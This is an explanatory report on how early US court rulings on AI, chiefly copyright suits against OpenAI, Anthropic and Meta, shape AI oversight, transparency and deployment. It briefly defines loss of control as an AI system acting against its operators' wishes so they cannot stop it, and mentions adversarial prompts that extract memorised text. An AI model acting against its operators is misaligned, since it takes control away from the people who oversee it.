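# Early AI Court Rulings as Unintended Safety Governance

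## How a private lawsuit becomes a rule for AI

Since about 2020, a growing number of lawsuits in the United States have concerned artificial intelligence. Authors and newspapers have sued developers for training models on their work. Parents have sued over chatbots their children used. An online retailer has sued the maker of an AI agent that shops on its site, and a developer has sued California over a law that requires it to describe its training data. Few of these plaintiffs asked a court to protect the public from dangerous AI, but the rulings still affect how much outsiders can learn about an AI system, who can check or stop it, and on what terms a company may release it.

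Statutes written for AI are few and recent, so judges mostly decide disputes about AI by applying older law on copyright, product liability, computer access and the constitutional protection of speech. They can do so because the United States is a common-law country. In a common-law system, a court's decision settles the dispute in front of it and also becomes precedent, which later courts must follow if it is binding and may follow if it is persuasive. A lawsuit between two parties can therefore create a rule for thousands of people who took no part in it.

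### One lawsuit from complaint to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Pennsylvania asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain. She follows its instructions to pour in one cleaning product and then another, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas that damages her lungs. She sues the developer, a California company, in the federal trial court in Philadelphia.

Her lawyer begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts she alleges, her legal claims and the remedy she wants. She claims a design defect, meaning the product was unreasonably dangerous because of how the company designed it, and asks for money. A complaint binds nobody, though reporters, legislators and other injured users can read it. It also limits what the case is about, because judges decide the claims the parties bring, so nobody in this lawsuit will ask whether the same chatbot would help someone make the gas on purpose.

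The developer usually answers with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then give the woman a remedy. The company might argue that a chatbot is a service and that product-liability law does not cover it. The judge rules on that argument before any witness has testified. If she denies the motion, the case continues, but she has not found that the chatbot was defective. Her written opinion is only persuasive precedent, so even another judge on the same court may disagree with it. But when a field has no binding decisions, lawyers quote whatever opinions exist.

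A plaintiff who wants an immediate change can ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that forbids or requires conduct while the case is pending. The judge's decision depends partly on who is likely to win. The order binds only the defendant and those who act with it, but a company that runs one chatbot for all its users may find it easiest to make the change for everyone.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side can force the other to hand over documents, data and testimony. The woman's lawyers may obtain the developer's safety tests, its records of similar incidents and the emails in which employees discussed the release date. The public may see little of this, because judges commonly issue a protective order that limits who may see the material. The lawyers who learn the most about the system must then keep what they learned confidential.

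After discovery, either side can move for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters. If the judge denies the motion, the parties go to trial or settle. A jury's verdict binds the parties but sets no precedent, since jurors give no reasons, although a large award will interest other developers and their insurers. A settlement is a contract that ends the dispute and can require confidentiality, and it normally leaves the judge's earlier opinions in place. Because most civil cases end before trial, a ruling on a motion to dismiss, based on unproven facts, may be the only law a lawsuit produces.

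If the case does reach a final judgment, the loser can appeal. An appeal from the federal court in Philadelphia goes to the Third Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, where three judges review the trial judge's legal conclusions and mostly accept the facts found at trial. Their published opinion binds every federal trial judge in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and judges elsewhere may treat it as persuasive. Product liability is state law, so the three judges would be predicting how Pennsylvania's supreme court would rule, and that court could later rule differently. On a federal question such as copyright or free speech, the US Supreme Court has the last word among courts.

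Only the holding of an appellate opinion, the part the court needed to decide the case, is binding. Any remark beyond that is called a dictum. Suppose the Third Circuit holds that a consumer chatbot is a product, and adds that a developer who had tested for dangerous household advice would have had a stronger case. The remark about testing is a dictum, so a later judge may disregard it. A developer's lawyers would still be unwise to ignore it, because it shows what three judges think a careful company does.

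### Who may speak, and for whom

The Constitution confines federal courts to actual cases and controversies. A plaintiff must therefore have standing, which requires a concrete injury of its own that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The woman with damaged lungs has standing, but a research institute that has found the same fault and fears for other users does not, however good its evidence.

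An outsider can ask to become a party to a pending case through a procedure called intervention. A federal judge must admit an applicant who asks in time and has an interest that the outcome could impair and that no existing party will adequately protect. The judge may also admit someone whose claim or defence shares a question of law or fact with the case. Existing parties often resist intervention because an intervenor can take part in discovery and object to their proposals.

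An amicus brief asks for less. It is a written argument that a non-party, called an amicus (plural amici), files with the court. In the federal appeals courts, the federal government and the states may file without permission, while others generally need the parties' consent or the court's. In trial courts, the judge largely decides who may file. An amicus cannot demand documents, call witnesses, add a claim or appeal, and the court need not respond to its arguments. Amici also tend to join on appeal, after the parties have determined which facts are in the record. An institute that joined the drain case at that point could explain the wider danger only by commenting on evidence that the two parties had chosen for their own reasons.

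Such outsiders might speak for what this report calls the safety interest, which is the interest of people outside a lawsuit in not being seriously harmed by AI systems. In the broad sense, it covers harm to any user or third party, such as the next person with a blocked drain. In the narrow sense, it covers catastrophic harm, such as an attack with mass casualties that a model helped to plan, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The injured woman's interest is fairly close to the broad one, since a verdict for her gives the developer a reason to protect others. The narrow interest is a poor basis for standing because a catastrophe that has not happened has injured nobody, so courts will mostly address it while deciding other questions.

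A ruling can affect the safety interest by changing oversight (who may examine an AI system, correct it or shut it down), transparency (what a developer must reveal, and to whom) or deployment (whether a company may release a system, in what form and to which users). In the drain case, a holding that chatbots are products affects deployment, because the company must then design against foreseeable injuries before release. An order to produce safety tests affects transparency, and also oversight if the judge allows outside experts to study the results. Some effects may be bad for safety. For example, a developer may write fewer test reports after seeing its own become the plaintiff's strongest evidence.

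### Adjudication as regulation

The law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman (2024) argued in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* that private lawsuits already regulate AI, though people who work on AI governance don't count them as regulation. She uses "regulation" to mean any constraint that an action or policy imposes, intended or not. In her account, courts regulate both by announcing principles in their rulings that others must take into account and by creating a prospect of liability that changes what companies do before anyone sues them.

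Many of the early AI cases rest on a statute, the Copyright Act of 1976, but Solow-Niederman argues that judges still have room to shape the law because copyright has always worked much like common law. Judges created fair use, the American defence that allows some copying without permission, and the House report on the 1976 Act stated that the Act was not meant to freeze the doctrine.

Solow-Niederman used a small sample of fourteen private lawsuits over generative AI, all filed in American courts by October 1, 2023, and all still pending. She started with a litigation database at George Washington University, removed a British case and a challenge under administrative law, searched for further suits against the main developers, and dropped two that had already ended. By comparison, *Beyond Regulation* (Isadora Valadares Assunção, May 2025) discusses 500 AI cases worldwide. Solow-Niederman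 used her fourteen cases as illustrations. They are direct evidence of who sued, where and with what claims, but her claims about the effect of final rulings are predictions.

She says one benefit of lawsuits is that they supply concrete facts. In *A.T. v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action over scraped personal data, the lead plaintiff described the political views and technical advice he had posted online. A judge can then ask whether using these posts in this way injured this man, which is easier to answer than whether generative AI threatens privacy. Lawsuits can also set an agenda, even when they fail. In the month that the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued OpenAI, the Authors Guild published an open letter with thousands of signatures against the unpaid use of books, and an artist who was suing the image-generator company Stability AI testified before a Senate subcommittee.

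The benefit that matters most for safety is forced disclosure, though in Solow-Niederman's best example the company avoided it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel suit in Georgia, OpenAI tried to move the case from state to federal court. That required proof that the two sides were citizens of different states, so the federal judge ordered OpenAI to name every member of the limited liability company in question. OpenAI withdrew its request and went back to state court. The episode is good evidence that a court can demand information a company would rather not reveal, and that the company may be able to avoid providing it. In a later passage, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *When AI Broke Law* (2026), Solow-Niederman objects more sharply that a leading developer can call data public enough to scrape and then call its training data too private to disclose.

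But the facts of a lawsuit may be unrepresentative. In its complaint against Stability AI, the photo agency Getty Images set one of its football photographs beside an image from Stability's model. In the generated image, a player's leg bends unnaturally, two athletes' arms merge, and a blurred Getty mark appears. The distortions have little to do with whether Stability infringed a copyright, and the mark relates to a separate trademark claim, which no other suit in the sample included. A judge influenced by the picture might still write a rule for image generators in general.

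Solow-Niederman also worried about who was suing. Many of the plaintiffs were established authors and artists or large companies, with money at stake and a clear legal claim. Others had neither. In *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, a suit over an AI coding assistant, the judge dismissed the privacy claims in 2023 because the plaintiffs had not identified the sensitive information at issue and so had not shown an injury. She thinks a class action does not solve this problem, because it combines individual grievances without addressing the collective harm.

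The cases were also geographically concentrated. Apart from suits in New York, Delaware and Georgia, every case in the sample was in the Northern District of California, where many of the developers have their headquarters, and several were before the same judge. Local juries, local experience and familiar lawyers can all affect a result, and one judge's unusual ruling has more influence when few other judges are ruling. The pattern has persisted. In *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found many AI cases concentrated in California and New York.

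### Whether a vivid case makes a bad rule

The worry about unrepresentative facts is older than AI. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer attacked a belief that common-law lawyers take pride in, that judges make better rules because they have a real dispute in front of them. A rule covers a whole class of future events, so to write a good one, a judge has to estimate what that class looks like. Schauer argued that the case at hand distorts the estimate. People judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind (psychologists call this the availability heuristic), they stay too close to the first example they meet, and they notice in later examples whatever stood out in the first. A judge must also decide the case, and so is drawn towards whatever rule gives the right result for these two parties.

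Schauer's leading example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama official had won a libel verdict that threatened to cripple the civil rights movement and the newspapers that carried its message. The Supreme Court, which had almost no experience of libel, responded with a rule that public officials can win only if the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Schauer argued that the justices would hardly have written this rule if asked for a general rule on libel, though he did not say it was wrong. He noted that no other country had adopted it in forty years. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court tightened the test for expert witnesses in a case about an expert who blamed the design of a tyre that its owner had driven bald and repaired badly. The resulting rule made sense for bogus experts, but the justices had no serious data on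 how many experts were bogus.

Schauer doubted that later cases would repair such errors, because of what economists call the selection effect. Disputes tend to reach a court when both sides think they can win. Once a rule is clear, even if it is clearly mistaken, the side it disfavours tends to give up or settle, so courts see few cases in which they could correct it.

The psychology is well established in general, but Schauer conceded that he had picked his legal examples to show that the distortion exists and could not say how often it occurs. He also conceded that legislators, too, write laws after vivid events. Megan's Law, which covers notifying communities about sex offenders, is named after a murdered child. He presented his claim that a real case distorts more than an imagined one as a hypothesis for others to test.

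Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, published alongside it, supplied some of the missing evidence. It describes an experiment in which Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people whether a man was liable for a defamatory post on an internet bulletin board. The answer depended partly on whether such a board resembles a newspaper. Participants who read good things about the man's character were more inclined to find for him, and they also changed their view of the analogy to match. This is troubling for AI litigation, where so much depends on whether a chatbot is more like a product, a publisher or a person talking. A sympathetic plaintiff may influence which of these comparisons seems right, as well as who wins the case.

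Rachlinski nevertheless declined to prefer legislatures, because courts have ways of learning that legislatures lack. Appellate judges are further removed from the grieving witness than the trial judge was. Courts in different states try different answers, and lawyers can compare them and abandon the foolish ones. Judges also see the same question from opposite sides. A consumer sues to escape a credit-card contract in one case, and a bank sues to enforce one in the next, whereas a legislature considers the issue once, as a proposal to change the status quo.

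He also thought it an advantage that courts' remedies are weak, mostly damages and orders against a single party. After barrels of chemical waste leaked under homes at Love Canal in New York, Congress passed a national clean-up law with standards that suited a residential neighbourhood but wasted money on empty land. A judge could not have made that mistake on a national scale. Over many cases, judges have also sorted the many ways products hurt people into manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. Emily Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, likewise found Schauer persuasive about the risks but too severe on the common law as a whole.

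Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of California's supreme court, applied this more hopeful view to AI in *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), before chatbots were in wide use. He argued that tort, contract and property law already regulate AI as a backstop, and that they should. He pointed out that judges had faced smaller versions of the problem long before. In 1982 an Arizona court had to decide whether a haulage company could owe punitive damages for failing to use information technology to keep its drivers from working excessive hours. In 2003 California's supreme court declined to hold that unwanted emails could count as trespass to a company's computers. Cuéllar argued that judges can work in this way only if AI systems involved in human decisions are explainable enough for people to deliberate about those decisions and revise them. *Law Proofing the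 Future* (2026) goes further and argues that general common-law tools serve new technology better than special statutes, which tend to entrench incumbents and adapt poorly to change.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI litigation meets the conditions for trial and error to work. Many courts need to see many versions of a problem and have time to compare results. So far, few courts have heard AI cases, the range of plaintiffs has been narrow, and developers replace their models faster than courts decide appeals. Solow-Niederman concluded that the remedy for bad AI adjudication may be more lawsuits from a wider range of people, together with narrow holdings in the first cases.

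She was particularly concerned about an early case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, filed in 2020, in which a legal publisher sued a start-up that had used the publisher's case summaries to train a search tool. She feared that a broad ruling for either side would govern chatbots that work quite differently. This would be an example of path dependence, the tendency of an early decision to shape later ones even when a fresh look would lead to a different result. Developers might also change their plans before any court had applied the ruling to them. If the start-up won, they could read the decision as permission to scrape similar material. If it lost, they might settle the claims against them or decide that the legal risk was too high to build a system at all.

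## Copyright: the OpenAI training-data litigation and its 56 outside briefs

In September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross, a start-up, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. By then two federal judges in California had ruled for companies that trained chatbots on copyrighted books. A larger case, *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Newspapers, other publishers and authors accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing their copyrights by training language models on their work, and outsiders have filed 56 amicus briefs. Stein's ruling will affect what records developers keep of their training data, how they handle text that a model has memorised, and who can afford to train a large model, even though nobody has asked him to decide whether the models are safe.

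### How the four factors apply to training

To train a language model, a developer collects a vast amount of text, copies it and runs the copies through the model, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Copyright gives authors control over copying, so a developer without a licence relies on fair use. The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh together:

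- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the defendant used;
- the effect on the work's potential market or value.

The dispute about purpose is mostly over whether training is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a further purpose instead of replacing the original. Developers argue that people read a novel for pleasure, while training extracts statistical patterns from it. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, replies that training has no transformative purpose, and that such a purpose would not settle the matter. It relies on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). The foundation had licensed a magazine to use a Warhol portrait based on a photographer's picture. The Supreme Court ruled for the photographer because she licensed her own pictures for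 the same purpose.

The nature of the work and the amount used usually matter less. Novels get stronger protection than news reports, and training copies whole works, which would normally count against the developer. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which supports OpenAI, responds that the amount should be measured by how much text reaches the public, and that training copies do not reach anyone.

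Rightsholders allege several kinds of market harm. A chatbot may repeat an article so closely that nobody needs to buy it. A developer that copies for free may deprive a publisher of a licence fee. A model may produce so much new writing that human authors sell less, even if it copies none of their sentences. The argument about lost fees is partly circular, because a publisher has lost a fee only if the developer needed a licence. Matthew Sag, a law professor whose brief supports neither side, argues in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that nobody has a right to charge for transformative uses. The Copyright Alliance points to licences that developers have already bought, such as OpenAI's 2023 agreement with the Associated Press.

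For safety, the most important question is what counts as one "use". A developer acquires text, trains on it and sells access to a model that produces more text. The US Department of Justice wants Stein to judge training alone and leave the outputs for separate claims. If he considers the three stages together, the source of the data and the filters on the chatbot can affect whether the training was lawful.

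### Three earlier rulings

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning purchased books were both fair use. He held that building a permanent library from pirated copies was a separate use and was not fair.

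Alsup then allowed the authors to represent a class of people who owned rights in the pirated books. Copyright law permits damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, and technology groups told the appeals court that the class action threatened the whole industry with "ruinous financial liability", PYMNTS reported. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement won approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). No appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of training.

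Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors, in the same federal district. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but he gave more weight to its effect on the market and set out a theory called market dilution. Under this theory, a model trained on romance novels can help people produce any number of new ones, which together may take readers from human authors and reduce their incentive to write, even if none resembles an existing book. Chhabria therefore thought developers would generally have to pay for training material. Meta still won because the plaintiffs had barely raised the argument and had no good evidence for it.

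The holding in *Kadrey* favours developers, although its best-known passage, which is dictum, favours authors. The plaintiffs have since asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

The US Department of Justice uses Joan Didion as an example to argue against market dilution. As a teenager she typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and later she competed with him for readers. The department argues that, under Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway money each time she published. Alsup had made a similar comparison with schoolchildren learning to write. Digital Content Next's *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for Big Tech* (2025) recounts that Chhabria rejected that comparison as "inapt" because a model can flood a market in a way that a pupil cannot. The Didion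 example does not address this difference in scale. The department's better argument is that copyright protects expression, not genre, so a new romance novel that copies no protected expression does no legally recognised harm to an older one.

The third ruling concerns a different kind of product, a search tool that ROSS Intelligence intended to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. The tool answered questions by finding relevant judicial opinions and did not write its own text. The case summaries in dispute were Westlaw's headnotes, each of which states a point of law from an opinion. ROSS used material that a contractor had derived from them.

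The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left fair use for a jury, but in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) he ruled for Thomson Reuters. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, reported that the nature of the work and the amount used favoured ROSS, while purpose and market effect favoured Thomson Reuters. On market effect, Bibas considered it enough that ROSS had affected a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever used the headnotes for that purpose.

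The Third Circuit affirmed on September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that ROSS's use of them was not fair because ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used them for a highly similar purpose. The decision was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

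Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* noted that the panel had stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expected litigants to test the reasoning in such cases almost immediately. Some accounts already state the ruling more broadly. Mills reported that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, a rule that would cover most publishers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

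None of these rulings binds Stein, whose court is in the Second Circuit. He must follow that circuit's decision in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), which allowed Google to scan whole books for a search service that displayed only snippets. The US Department of Justice treats that case as close to decisive. The Copyright Alliance says *Google* is distinguishable and that *Warhol* has weakened the older decisions.

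### What Judge Stein must decide

A judicial panel combined about a dozen suits in April 2025 and sent them to Stein. The plaintiffs include the New York Times, the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. The Authors Guild leads a proposed class of book authors that includes George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. Stein has not certified the class. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule without a trial.

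The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI infringed by copying their works for training, including from pirated sources, and that its chatbots' outputs can also infringe. OpenAI answers that training is fair use and that the outputs do not infringe. Stein could rule differently on each stage, from copying to output, or on books and news. He could also find a real dispute of fact and send part of the case to a jury. As Sag points out, Stein's ruling will be the first in the Second Circuit on training language models, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

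Anyone is free to repeat a fact, but a chatbot that collects a reporter's findings and answers readers directly may remove the income that paid for the reporting. Novels mostly do not face this problem. Sag accepts that a judge could count this as market harm when the model creates a direct substitute for a particular source, although he calls market dilution in general a losing theory.

Sag also thinks Stein should not follow Alsup in treating downloading pirated books as a separate use when it is part of an integrated training process. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he considers the downloading under market effect. Publishers were not generally selling digital collections for training at the time, so Stein would have to decide whether OpenAI could reasonably have bought and scanned millions of printed books.

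The evidence for dilution weakened in October, when Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accused the study's author of failing to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion to strike the study.

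The court has already ruled on a smaller question about robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Obeying it is voluntary. Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted work. The court dismissed the claim because robots.txt directives are "merely requests" and do not effectively control access (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

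The ruling does not decide whether copying the pages infringed copyright, but it means that an owner who wants this statute's protection needs a real barrier, such as a login. One likely result is a more closed web, which would hinder independent researchers as well as AI companies. People who write safety tests may face a similar problem. Some add a marker to request that developers leave the test out of their training data, so that a model cannot memorise the answers. By the court's reasoning, that marker is also only a request. Both effects are inferences, and other courts may also rule on the issue, because Canadian news publishers included circumvention claims in a suit against Anthropic in October 2026, according to Mills.

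### Who filed the 56 briefs

The court had received 52 briefs by the October 30 deadline, by Albanese's count, and Stein approved the filing of 56 on November 6. Of those 56, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 support neither. Kang, who works for Authors Alliance, one of the filers, thinks the total is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. By contrast, nobody had filed an amicus brief on the fair-use motion in *Bartz* as of April 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Alliance, American Publishers Assn file amicus briefs v. Meta* (2025). Outsiders supported Anthropic later, once the class action had made the case expensive. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic supported by amici briefs in 9th Circuit* (2025) lists library associations, technology trade groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights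 group, among them.

In *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Hendrix (2026) named filers behind at least 32 of the 56 briefs. The table groups most of these filers by type. One brief can have several filers, so counting the names in a cell does not give the number of briefs.

| Kind of filer | For the plaintiffs | For OpenAI and Microsoft | For neither side, or undeclared |
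|---|---|---|---|
| Trade associations | Association of American Publishers, Copyright Alliance, News/Media Alliance, America's Newspapers, Digital Content Next, two music-industry bodies | Computer & Communications Industry Association, NetChoice, TechNet, Consumer Technology Association, Chamber of Progress, Engine Advocacy | None named |
| Companies and investors | The talent agency WME | Midjourney, Runway, Khosla Ventures | Creative Artists Agency, Michael Moritz |
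| Unions and writers' groups | SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guilds, PEN America | Authors Alliance | None named |
| Newsrooms, libraries and reference works | ProPublica | American Library Association, Association of Research Libraries | Wikimedia Foundation |
| Policy and advocacy groups | Open Markets Institute | EFF, Public Knowledge | Center for AI and Digital Policy, Institute for Intellectual Property and Social Justice, Human Consent Foundation |
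| Scholars | Joseph Stiglitz | None named | Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman, Matthew Sag |
| Other individuals | Ken Burns, Ashley Judd, the former Google executive Jim Albrecht | Kevin Kelly, Trevor Lawrence Jr., two former members of Congress | Cate Blanchett, Steven Soderbergh |

Some of the neutral briefs still favour one side. The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency claimed to advocate no outcome, but Hendrix observed that their argument that AI training licences are workable favours the plaintiffs. Sag's brief also supports neither party, but it favours the developers on most points.

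The filers disagree mainly about money and the scope of copyright. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, published an index of the briefs under five headings: transformativeness, market harm, good faith, piracy and the licensing market. Kang reports that, by that index, at least 44 of the 56 briefs address market dilution, and only the licensing market drew more comment. The creative unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that better models would make genre-fiction authors worry about competition on Amazon. The EFF answered that copyright law gives Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, no right to keep rival romances off the market.

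No named filer is an organisation devoted mainly to preventing catastrophic harm from AI or to testing models for dangerous capabilities. None of the five headings concerns safety testing, dangerous capabilities or outside access to training data. This is good evidence that safety was not a main theme, but some briefs may still have raised it. Thirty-two briefs are little more than half of the total, and a list of names or headings would not reveal a paragraph about safety in a brief on licensing. The most likely exception is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that asked the Federal Trade Commission in 2023 to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. It filed here without declaring a side, which does not show whether it raised safety.

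Some of the arguments overlap with outsiders' interest in not being harmed by AI. Authors and publishers want to know what is in the training data, as an outside safety evaluator would. Techstrong's *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026), written by a publisher, complains that OpenAI's public descriptions do not let the publisher find out whether a given article was used to train a given model. But the publisher wants to find its own property, and its claim would not give an evaluator access to the rest of the training data.

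The national-security arguments in the litigation support the developers. The US Department of Justice argues that legal rules that hinder AI development would help foreign adversaries. It quotes an executive order which says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", but it concludes that the country needs the best technology quickly and does not discuss what someone might do with an American model. *ROSS Says Anthropic Case Supports 3rd Circ. IP Appeal* (Lidgett, 2026) reports that ROSS made a national-security argument in its own appeal in March 2026.

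The federal government's filing is separate from the 56 briefs because a statute lets the Justice Department present the country's interests in any pending suit without the judge's permission. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reported that Chamber of Progress, an industry group, had asked President Trump in October 2025 to order the department into AI copyright cases. That request came almost a year before the filing, but the timing does not show that it caused the filing.

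### What each outcome would change

Copyright suits have already given developers a reason to filter what their models produce. In *Bartz*, Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to stop infringing text from reaching them. Edward Lee, a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had not shown infringing outputs. Lee (2025) also warned that if a model routinely repeats protected text because its guardrails are insufficient, even the training might not be fair use. OpenAI (2026) devoted several pages of its summary-judgment motion to how it prevents "regurgitation", or repeating training text nearly word for word. The filters and their use in court are documented, but it is an inference that developers built them mainly out of fear of copyright suits.

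These filters can also protect people whose personal details a model has memorised, but they change only what users see, and the memorised text remains in the model. Sag argues that a court should look at how models ordinarily behave, not at fragments that determined researchers can extract with adversarial prompts. This is reasonable for copyright, since a publisher loses few sales to someone who spends hours extracting an article. Safety testers, however, need to know what a determined user can extract, because one person who obtains instructions for a weapon may be enough to cause a disaster. A company could therefore win its copyright case with evidence that would be useless for testing safety. Filters also don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's software, so a rule that made fair use depend on output filters would discourage companies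 from publishing weights. Whether that is good for safety depends on the model, since published weights help both independent researchers and malicious users.

If Stein accepts the government's argument in full, training will be fair use whatever the outputs look like, and plaintiffs will have to sue over particular outputs that resemble their work. As far as training is concerned, developers would then have less reason to keep records of where each item of data came from and on what terms. They would also have less reason to hide what they used. At present, a company that publishes a list of its training data helps potential plaintiffs identify claims. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 an OpenAI representative told California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set. Even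 after a clear win for developers, companies might well keep the list private because competitors would still want to see it, and fewer plaintiffs would be able to obtain it through discovery.

Stein could also hold that training is fair use in principle but that pirated sources count against it. The US Copyright Office came close to this position in a May 2025 report. It treated the source of the data, the safeguards on outputs and the availability of licences as central facts, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. Developers would then need proof that they obtained their training data lawfully, and the *Bartz* settlement shows that lacking it can be expensive.

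Better records of training data could also help with safety. An evaluator needs to know what was in the data to tell whether a model was trained on laboratory protocols for a dangerous pathogen or the answers to a safety test. But a licence shows only that a copy was lawful. A licensed virology textbook may be more dangerous than a pirated romance novel, and provenance records written for copyright lawyers may omit details a biologist would ask about.

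The same rule would give a company that had already used pirated books a reason to hide its records, because they would become evidence against it. OpenAI deleted some of its training datasets, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered its in-house lawyers to share their messages about the deletion with the authors suing the company, rejecting OpenAI's claim that the messages were privileged, Law360 reported. Deleting a dataset does not prove an intention to hide anything, but it does prevent safety researchers from examining the data.

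If Stein rules that the training was not fair use, the Copyright Act would let him order the destruction of infringing copies and of the items used to make them. In its original complaint of December 2023, the New York Times asked for the destruction of all models and training sets that contained its work. The parties would have to argue about whether a model counts as a copy, which depends partly on how much text it has memorised. The US Department of Justice argues in a footnote that any remedy must go no further than the plaintiffs need. It says that if a tiny share of outputs reproduced articles, that would not justify an order against outputs in general, let alone against training. In *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and kept its models.

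An order to destroy a widely used model is therefore possible but unlikely, and its effects can only be inferred. It would withdraw the model for a reason unrelated to danger, and a replacement built in a hurry would need new safety tests. Researchers who study how older models behave would lose access to it. The order might still help courts learn how to verify that a company has deleted every copy of a model, which anyone enforcing the recall of a dangerous model would also need to do.

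A ruling for the plaintiffs would more likely lead to payment. The US Department of Justice argues that only the largest technology companies might have the capital for licence fees, which would leave an oligopoly. Sag considers full licensing of internet-scale data impossible, because finding and paying each rightsholder would usually cost more than the permission is worth. But Kang reports that the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that favours stronger competition, told Stein that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is a competition problem too. Companies already buy licences and pay large settlements, but the claim that these costs will concentrate the industry is a prediction. It is plausible, because few start-ups could have paid what Anthropic paid.

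Concentration could improve or reduce safety. Regulators might find it easier to inspect five developers than fifty, but the public would depend more on those five. Universities and non-profit groups that train models to study them would suffer most if they had to pay commercial rates. They might escape the fees, because the Copyright Office report recognised that fair use may protect some noncommercial research. Developers could also move training to countries with weaker copyright, and American courts and state safety laws would then have less influence over them.

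The parties may settle before any of this happens. The EFF, which favours the developers, suspects that the existing suits are largely attempts to gain leverage in negotiations. A settlement would probably give licensing deals to publishers with enough material to bargain over and little to anyone else. It would leave the legal status of training undecided in the Second Circuit. It could also keep much of what the plaintiffs' lawyers have learned about OpenAI's data out of public view. They have learned a good deal, partly through a long dispute over users' chat logs.

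## Chat logs and sealed evidence: what discovery reveals, and to whom

The newspapers suing OpenAI say ChatGPT repeats their articles to its users. The most direct evidence is ChatGPT's conversations with those users. OpenAI stores tens of billions of these conversations but deletes others, often because a user asks it to. In January 2025 the newspapers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages discovery for Judge Stein, to stop the deletions. She declined to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set the deleted chats aside or anonymise them.

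Four months later, OpenAI had still not said whether it would. On May 13, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This included chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase or that privacy laws might require it to erase.

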